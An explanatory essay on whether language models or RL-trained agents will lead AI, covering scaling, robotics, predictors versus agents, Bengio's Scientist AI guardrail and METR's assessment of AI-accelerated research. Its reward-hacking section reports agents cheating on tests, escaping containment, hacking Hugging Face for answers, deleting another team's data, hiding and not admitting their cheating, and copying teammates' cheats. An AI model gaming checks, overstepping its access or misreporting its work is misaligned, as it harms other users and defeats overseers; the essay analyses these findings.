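In Craftax, the advantage of a larger network also reversed at one point. It beat a smaller network at 10¹⁴ FLOP, fell behind at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then discovered that entering a dungeon earned more reward and stopped fighting. The switch required no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from getting more practice with the same compute. Predictors have less of this trouble because their training text stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues conclude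 that no single scaling law may hold for every RL environment.

Beam's pretraining took about 330,000 times as much compute as the biggest Craftax run. Most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten million times the compute of that run. Other developers have trained game-playing agents on a larger scale than Craftax. The updates to OpenAI Five alone took 6,700 times as much compute as the biggest Craftax run, but these developers did not publish a scaling law that extends to such sizes.

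Money does not explain the gap. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 10% utilisation, would finish 10¹⁹ FLOP in about 28 hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, half of Ineffable's funding would buy 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for one run on the scale of a frontier language model. The harder problem is finding something worth learning for a run that long. Craftax has a maximum score, and an agent that reached it would still have learned only Craftax. The Elo line ranks agents within one game and doesn't measure what they could do outside it.

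### New games and robots

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to measuring what Sutton cares about. Players get simple video games without instructions and have to discover both the controls and the goal. People can solve all the games. When the foundation launched the full test in March 2026, the leading language models scored below 1%.

The scoring severely penalizes extra actions. It divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the AI uses and squares the result, so a model that finishes a level in ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for it. Language models have also improved a great deal since March, so these scores reflect their weaknesses at that time better than their current ones.

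The winning entry scored 12.6% in a 2025 preview contest that used different games and a different scoring method. This entry was a small network that learned while playing which actions would change the screen, and it beat entries built on language models. Learning during a task can therefore help more than broad knowledge when the task is unfamiliar. The winner still solved only a small part of the test, and it had no knowledge it could use in other kinds of work.

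Robots offer a more practical comparison, because text contains little about how to move a hand. Even so, the best-known controllers for robot arms start from pretrained models. The company Physical Intelligence built its controller π0 (2024) on a three-billion-parameter model pretrained on images and text, then trained it to imitate recordings of human operators. Google's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T also start from this kind of model. After pretraining, the model can already recognize a mug and interpret "put it in the sink", so it only has to learn the movement from the recordings.

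As in hybrid language models, imitation comes first and RL then improves on it. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) learned from its own attempts and from human corrections, which more than doubled its throughput on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso.

Robots can learn to walk through RL from scratch. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) started with a random network and trained a four-legged robot by simulating thousands of copies at once. It learned to cross flat ground in under four minutes and rough ground in about twenty. Walking suits this method because simulators represent legs and floors well, a fall gives an immediate signal, and the task needs no knowledge of household objects such as mugs or sinks. RL from scratch can lead in domains with these features, though pretrained models lead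 where a robot has to understand what people want.

### Memory, long contexts and frequent retraining

Developers of language models can accept that a model must keep learning while in use but deny that this requires a new kind of AI. GPT-3 showed that a model can learn from its prompt. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Adapting to the user who switches between short and long replies is even easier, because the prompt contains the last few requests.

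A model's context eventually fills up. If a person takes in 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens, a context of a million tokens covers 37 days. A model can extend this to years by writing notes and looking them up later. But notes record facts better than skills, so a model that relies on them may have to work out a procedure again each time instead of becoming fluent at it.

Retraining puts new skills into the parameters. In 2025, Cursor described how it updated the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It released a version, collected users' reactions and trained the next version on them, in a cycle of about two hours. A developer can prevent most forgetting by mixing old data with new during retraining. Sutton would like to avoid replaying old data because it takes storage and energy, but a company with a data centre can pay for both.

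Frequent retraining works best when many users need the same improvement. It is less suited to teaching a model one firm's habits, because the firm may not want its data in a shared model, and keeping a separate copy for every customer costs more. It would also be too slow for a robot that has to adapt to a damaged leg within seconds.

If these substitutes fail, developers could still keep language models competitive by making them learn continually. Continual backpropagation doesn't require a network to start with random parameters, so a developer could apply it, or a successor to NetworkIDBD, to a pretrained model. Sutton could then be right that intelligence needs continual learning, even if the field doesn't need the "thorough reworking" he calls for. His programme would displace language models only if starting without human data were an advantage in itself, for example because pretrained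 habits stopped an agent from finding better ones.

### How soon a new method could lead

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence. In a survey of 475 people for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. They answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. The question also didn't cover what would have to change, so someone who thought language models needed better memory could give the same answer as someone who wanted to start again from RL.

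The Google DeepMind paper *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists a technological paradigm shift as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself.

Past methods took anywhere from one year to more than twenty to go from a convincing demonstration to the lead in their field:

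| Method | Early demonstration | Lead | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional networks for images | Reading handwritten digits, 1989 | Winning the ImageNet contest, 2012 | 23 |
| RL with neural networks in board games | TD-Gammon at backgammon, 1992 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 24 |
| Diffusion models for making images | First paper, 2015 | Leading image generators, 2022 | 7 |
| Pretrained transformers for language | GPT-1, 2018 | GPT-3, 2020 | 2 |
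| Large-scale RL on language-model reasoning | OpenAI's RLSlow project, 2023 | o1, 2024 | 1 |

The dates are partly judgment calls, but the differences are too large for other plausible dates to erase them. Slow chips held back convolutional networks and game-playing RL for decades, and convolutional networks also lacked enough image data. The two quickest methods could use existing chips, software and text, and RL on reasoning also started from a trained language model.

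An agent that learns without human data would have the chips from the start, but it would need new environments and could not build on an existing pretrained model. Its lag might therefore be longer than two years but much shorter than twenty. To lead by the end of 2028, it would have to show broad ability almost immediately and then advance as quickly as GPT-1's successors did. If its first convincing demonstration came in 2028, it could take as long as diffusion models did and still lead by about 2035. Even that may be too optimistic, because the table leaves out all the methods that started well but never led.

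## The pressure to turn predictors into agents, and the reasons to resist it

Pure predictors could lose the lead even if nobody finds a new way to train agents. The owners of a model trained only by prediction could turn it into an agent, even one that matched every rival in knowledge and reasoning, because customers want finished work as well as advice. Some researchers want to resist that pressure because they think predictors are safer.

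### Why tools might lose to agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools and would beat them in the market.

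The market argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and AI does the rest s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the AI becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/h, where h is the human's share of the original delay. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half of the delay, so better software can at most double its speed. As AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and removing them becomes more profitable. An agent can therefore win customers even if it does the job slightly worse.

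Human supervisors may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misclicks. People who only approve an AI's choices also get less practice and become worse at spotting bad ones.

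The argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a model has to find a material's melting point between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree, and each experiment shows only whether the material is solid or liquid at one temperature. If the model picks the temperatures, 10 experiments are enough, because each one can halve the remaining range. It needs on the order of 1,000 if someone else picks the temperatures at random.

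Gwern also argues that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. But developers have limited budgets, and an agent has to use some of its training to learn when to act. Gwern concedes that agents can need much more compute and that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. GPT-3 became more general than any game-playing agent by learning from text it didn't select.

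Many of Gwern's examples don't require an agent in the usual sense, either. One is attention, which lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others. Language models learn to do this through ordinary prediction. A separate program can also choose the training data for a model that only predicts. The market argument is harder to answer because it applies to any tool that needs a person to carry out its advice.

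A tool might even recommend becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planner asked to make the best use of its owner's resources should count itself as one of those resources. The best plan may then be for the AI to act on its owner's behalf, even if it has no desire for independence.

### How far a predictor could compete

Hubinger and colleagues argue that predictors could keep up with agents for some time. They propose giving a model text whose most likely continuation is useful work. For example, a developer could show it a document in which a researcher starts a project, then ask for the report the same researcher would write a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered.

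Their case has four main premises:

1. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and later training mostly brings those abilities out.
2. A developer can elicit almost any of these abilities with the right prompt or fine-tuning while the model remains a predictor.
3. People can make long-term plans, so a model that predicts capable people can produce such plans without having goals of its own.
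4. The first AI systems able to transform the world will not need abilities beyond those of the best groups of people.

The first premise is less plausible for a model like Beam than it was in early 2023, when RL took only a percent or two of training compute. The second premise may also fail if RL adds abilities that no prompt could bring out of the base model in a reasonable number of attempts.

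Hubinger and colleagues also limit what the model may predict. The more brilliant the text a developer asks for, the more likely the model is to predict what an AI would write, and that AI might have harmful aims. They therefore want the model to predict only what people would write. This limits it to tasks that a group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in, say, five years, which they call the "max human" level. They accept that agents would outperform predictors above this level. This limit is high, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 may not exceed it, because nobody knows what a team of mathematicians would have proved with five undisturbed years.

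They see a more immediate problem in how a model divides up its reasoning. A mathematician with 200 tedious cases to check might spend a week looking for an elegant argument that avoids them, while a model could check all 200 in minutes. A model that predicts the mathematician would look for the elegant argument too. The developer could ask the imagined mathematician to divide the problem in a way that suits an AI. But that request would be evidence that the imagined world contains capable AIs, which makes the model more likely to start predicting one. RL avoids this problem by rewarding whichever approach works.

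Hubinger and colleagues accept these restrictions because they expect a predictor to be easier to make safe. In their account, a model that already contains detailed information about the world needs little extra information to represent the goal of predicting its data. The goal of satisfying human preferences is much harder to represent, so training for it is more likely to produce a model that has some simpler goal and conceals it. Pretraining also scores each token separately, which creates little incentive for the model to plan for the long term or take its own situation into account. RL can create both incentives, because it rewards actions for their later effects and because a model can score higher if it uses information about how it is being scored.

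### Two errors of agents made from predictors

A predictor can also perform worse as an agent than its knowledge would suggest. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two errors that even a perfect predictor would make. Both occur when a model that learned from records of other agents' actions begins to act for itself.

In an auto-suggestive delusion, the model treats its own action as evidence of something it never observed. Suppose an expert trader always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A model learns from records of the trades and profits, but the records leave out what the expert knew. In the records, every trade led to a profit. When the model trades in the expert's place, it buys half the time and sells half the time. After each trade it predicts a profit with certainty,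 but only half of its trades are profitable.

A language model may do something similar when it is uncertain who wrote a paper and outputs "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the name in the text is then evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and the model repeats the mistake with increasing confidence.

In the other error, predictor-policy incoherence, the model acts as if it will play badly later. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart on each of three turns. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to choose diamonds throughout.

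Suppose we train a model on games by players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because they usually fail to choose two more diamonds, while those who start with a heart win half. Two thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart, and a model asked to play as a winner would starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it does start with a diamond, it chooses two more and wins, because every recorded winner who started with a diamond did the same. The model avoids the diamond because of other players' mistakes, even though it would not make those mistakes itself.

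Training the model on its own winning games corrects this:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players in the data | 50% | 38% |
| Predictor asked to continue as a winner | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, and Douglas and colleagues prove that this simple form of RL leads to the best possible policy in the limit. Retraining also corrects the trader's delusion if the new records include the losses, because the model learns that its own purchases do not predict a rise. But the model still lacks the expert's information, so it becomes less overconfident without necessarily making more money.

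An experiment with a simulated padlock shows the same difference. The model learned from experts who knew the positions of all 15 switches, including those that changed from game to game. It therefore predicted that its first guess at the changing positions would open the lock. Training the model on its own attempts reduced a measure of this delusion about eightfold but raised its success rate only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained on random play instead succeeded 0.05% of the time. The first model thus got nearly all of its skill from learning to predict experts, and practice mainly corrected its predictions about whether its own guesses would work.

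Douglas and colleagues also tested a small model at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. Two rounds of training on its own games raised the model's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Their direct measure of incoherence did not fall consistently, so the score may have improved for reasons other than a drop in incoherence.

These results suggest that a good agent needs some training on its own actions, but they don't show that it needs much. They come from small models in artificial games, so the size of the handicap in a large language model is unknown. It is probably smaller when the model sees the real result of each action before taking the next one, as PaLM did in the ReAct experiments. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might leave the errors in place to limit what a powerful predictor can do as an agent.

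### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build predictors that are not agents. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Unlike a language model, which predicts what people would write, Scientist AI is supposed to estimate what is true. If most articles about a diet praise it, a language model should predict more praise, but Scientist AI would also account for the possibility that the writers were wrong.

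Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. This check could take seconds, which would remove most of the delay that Gwern expects from human supervisors. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, made a formal safety case for an AI that would monitor and block other models. A safety case argues that a system would be safe, but it doesn't show that the system would be as capable as its rivals.

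A guardrail would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one. People would have to review those harmless actions, or the agent would have to work around the blocks. The guardrail would also have to predict the consequences of an agent's plans, even when the agent was better at planning than the guardrail.

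Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Canada and Germany have since promised up to $300 million, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. $300 million would buy about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2.50 per chip-hour, on chips that peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 30% utilisation. That is more than most of the Claude models of 2026 each took. But experiments use most of a developer's compute. If only a tenth of the money went to a final training run, that run would still be about four times as large as Beam's pretraining. LawZero could afford to train a capable model, but it could hardly match the leading companies year after year.

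If the guardrail worked, it would probably speed up the move to agents by making them safer to use. The most capable system could then be an agent trained with RL, with a predictor checking its actions. Pure predictors would lead only if Scientist AI answered hard questions better than RL-trained models do. Even then, someone could ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, and repeat. To prevent this, LawZero would have to control how people used the system as well as how it was trained.

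### What reward hacking costs

Agents have more opportunities for reward hacking than chatbots do. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

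The security start-up Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

A cheating rate matters more for some jobs than others. Suppose an agent saves $50 of a person's time on each task. The last column shows how much harm the average incident could do before the agent cost more than it saved:

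| Model | Runs with cheating | Break-even harm per incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | $6,250 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | $4,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | $1,220 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | $625 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | $270 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | $98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | $80 |

Ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, so the real break-even points could be higher. Low rates also add up over a long project. If each of 50 tasks carried an independent 0.8% risk of an incident, the chance of at least one would be 33%. At 4.1% per task, it would be 88%.

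Other tests found more cheating in OpenAI and Anthropic models, though most of those models were older. The UK's AISI asked five of them to find hidden pieces of text by breaking into simulated computer systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) adds that the models often did not admit it afterwards and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

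Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some models stopped searching the web for answers and started probing the test's infrastructure, and four cheated more than before.

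Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it then cheated. A company that runs hundreds of agents on one project therefore can't treat their failures as independent.

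None of these tests compares a model before and after RL, so they don't show how much of the cheating RL caused. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use RL heavily, had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. A developer can apparently keep most of the benefits of RL and still greatly reduce cheating, although a low measured rate could also mean that a model has become better at hiding its cheating.

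### Whether anything has slowed the move to agents

Safety concerns have not visibly slowed the move to agents. In August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AISI tests in which agents took unauthorised actions online made the news. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, both of which can work as agents. Anthropic did postpone its next large pretraining run to work on security and alignment, but that delays the predictive part of training.

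Customers seem to be pushing developers towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Most failures may be too minor to change that. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as causing minor or no harm, and 3.4% as severe. Customers with complaints like these may choose a more reliable agent instead of going back to a tool.

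The effect of law is harder to judge, because a rule can stop a product before anyone announces it. Liability could have a large effect by changing the break-even calculation. Suppose an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks and saves a company $50 per task. If an average incident costs the company $1,000, the expected loss is $8 per task and the agent is worth using. If courts or insurers raised the cost to $10,000, the expected loss would be $80 per task and the company would do better with a tool. It might also keep the agent and require human approval for the riskiest actions, which would bring back Gwern's bottleneck for those actions only.

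A general ban on agents would be difficult to enforce, because a suitable prompt and a short program are enough to make a base model act in a loop. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but says people will probably build agents anyway. It also warns that better language models could make those agents more dangerous once built, because they would have better planners to use.

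Restricting what AI systems may do would not necessarily bring back pure predictors, either. A developer could train a model with RL on millions of tasks and then sell it as an adviser whose every suggestion needs a person's approval. The model would behave like a tool but still be a hybrid. Only limits on RL itself would directly favour pure predictors, and inspectors would find them hard to check because the line between RL and imitation is unclear and developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. Without such limits, pure predictors could lead only by outperforming hybrids at the work customers pay for, and any developer with such a predictor could try to improve it further with RL.

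## Whether AI that improves AI would keep language models ahead or replace them

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If this speeds up research enough, ten years could bring as much progress as human researchers alone would make in several decades, and a method that now looks too immature to lead by 2035 might be ready in time. Faster research could instead let developers fix the weaknesses of language models before any rival catches up.

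### Degrees of self-improvement

At the lowest degree of self-improvement, AI writes code for researchers, who still choose the questions and judge the answers. At a higher degree, AI proposes ideas, tests them and decides what to try next. At the highest, each generation of AI is a better researcher than the one before, so the next generation arrives sooner.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher gets done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa points out that if researchers spent half their time on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and could skip none of it, faster coding could at most double the amount of code.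 An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers changed how they work, for instance by writing code to test ideas they would once have settled by argument.

Self-improvement at the highest degree doesn't necessarily accelerate. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation also takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, development times shrink by a fifth each time, to 9.6 months and then 7.7. Any number of generations would then fit into five years, unless something else limited progress. If each generation takes 1.8 times as much work, development times grow to 14.4 months and then 17.3, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better.

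Nobody knows which case applies to AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that improving chips at the historical rate now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. It also estimates that better chips, more investment and better algorithms together multiply the useful computing power available for AI by about ten each year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, although it would still need computing power for their experiments.

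### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how far self-improvement has gone comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, ending on October 29, 2026, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz writes that they also saw internal data on pretraining, RL and training compute, along with the scores of unreleased models.

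METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks. The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks:

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
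| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. Anthropic therefore uses AI for more than writing some code, but people still run the research.

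The public version leaves out METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details on bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The published figures don't separate pretraining from RL, but the sharp fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests at least some of the acceleration came from better prediction.

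Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. In September, Lambert (2026) interviewed Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain did not consider the companies' published data strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding tool was doubling every month, but this might only mean that they had moved their work over from ChatGPT. METR has since added data from inside one company, but outsiders can't check most of it.

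### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July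 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had acknowledged in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current models, so the declaration is partly a forecast.

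### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, drew a stronger conclusion from METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4% in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

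They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute. Suppose research labour and compute matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the pace of progress and doubling only one multiplies it by √2. With the same compute, making progress 1.7 times as fast would then take 1.7², or about 2.9, times as much research labour.

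They use several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of ability | July or December 2027 |
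| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Several of these methods start from the same data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the simple extrapolations also leave out further acceleration from automation, so the dates they predict could be too late. Staff may also overestimate their productivity when they report it themselves.

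The group has erred in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. One assessment then shifted those expectations so far that another, if it found a smaller speed-up, could shift them back.

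If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, it would almost certainly be a hybrid system built on a language model, because no other kind of system is close to doing such work. Hybrids would therefore still lead at that point. Whether they stayed ahead would depend on what kind of systems the AI researcher built.

### Three paths

Genewein and colleagues list paradigm shifts and self-improvement as two of four pathways to superintelligence, and note that progress on one can speed up the others. AI systems that do AI research might work on refining language models or on finding a replacement, so self-improvement alone doesn't determine which kind of system will lead.

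There are three ways it could affect the lead:

1. Language models improve their own recipe and extend their lead.
2. Language models discover a different method, and systems built with it take over.
3. A separate learner, trained without human text, improves itself and passes them.

### Language models extend their lead

This path requires that AI can speed up work on the current recipe, that the recipe can still be improved a lot, and that automated researchers improve faster than the research gets harder. METR's findings support the first requirement. An automated researcher also has clear targets here, because it can measure whether a change lowers pretraining loss or helps a model pass more tests after RL.

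Language models can improve their successors' training data, as well as their code, by writing solutions that pass a check. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, in which each generation leaves books and tools for the next.

Some abilities that critics find missing may not require a new method either. Genewein and colleagues see longer memory and continual learning as evolutions of the current paradigm, and large research communities already work on both. They also point out that a company could run millions of copies of a human-level model as an organisation, which might surpass any human organisation even if no copy were a genius.

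This path would keep hybrids ahead but might change how much of their training is RL. Genewein and colleagues report that the training stages after general pretraining, often RL on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining or more. If AI became good at building RL environments, the shortage of well-made tasks would ease, and RL could take up more than half of training compute.

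Weak generalisation could block this path. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which AI excels at everything people put into a benchmark or RL environment but does less well in real work. Millidge considers this unlikely, because RL already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expects tasks at which models have poor judgment or can't check their own work to keep limiting research for a while. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive.

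The clearest evidence against this path would be AI doing a rising share of research while models improved no faster than they did before 2025. That would suggest that the recipe was nearing its limits, or that the remaining problems were getting harder more quickly than AI was getting better at solving them.

### Language models discover their replacement

Language models would end their own lead only if a much better method exists and models doing AI research can find it. A developer would also have to use that method to build a system that performs better without pretraining on human data than with it. If pretraining still helped, the result would be another hybrid.

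In Patel's debate, Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten asks how far transformers trained with RL are from the best learner that a chip could run. (The transformer is the network design behind today's language models.) If the gap is small, a new method could add little and language models would probably keep their lead, but a large gap would greatly reward whoever finds a better learner. Byrnes's argument from the human brain suggests that the gap is large, but nobody has measured it.

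Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that models trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones from raw data, an idea they credit to the researcher Alexander Lerchner. In that case, AI systems doing research might recombine known methods without ever finding the missing one. But recombining known methods can produce major advances. AlphaZero combined search, neural networks and self-play, which all existed already, and the transformer relied on attention, which researchers had introduced three years earlier. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 also contained new constructions, so a search for new learning algorithms might not require a new kind of concept.

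AI systems could still learn by prediction even after a dramatic change of paradigm. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such a shift might involve brain-like chips, explicit world models or RL-based pretraining. A system on brain-like chips would still be a hybrid if it learned from text and then from reward, and a world model may be a pure predictor. RL-based pretraining could produce a system trained by RL from scratch, but developers might also apply it to human text.

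If AI systems spent years researching alternatives to language models and every promising learner still worked better when it started from a pretrained model, that would be strong evidence against AI-run research replacing language models. A single successful system without pretraining would be evidence for replacement only if adding human data did not improve it further.

### A separate learner passes language models

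A learner trained without human text could also overtake language models by improving itself. It would have to become good at finding better ways to learn, its improvements would have to build on one another, and language model developers would have to be unable to copy those improvements.

The best evidence that AI could start improving AI is an RL algorithm discovered by a machine. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the algorithm. Silver, who later founded Ineffable Intelligence, was a co-author.

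People usually write the rule by which an RL algorithm turns experience into changes to the agent's network. The DeepMind team let a program learn the rule:

1. Agents play many games. Each agent's network outputs its choice of actions and some extra predictions with no meaning assigned in advance.
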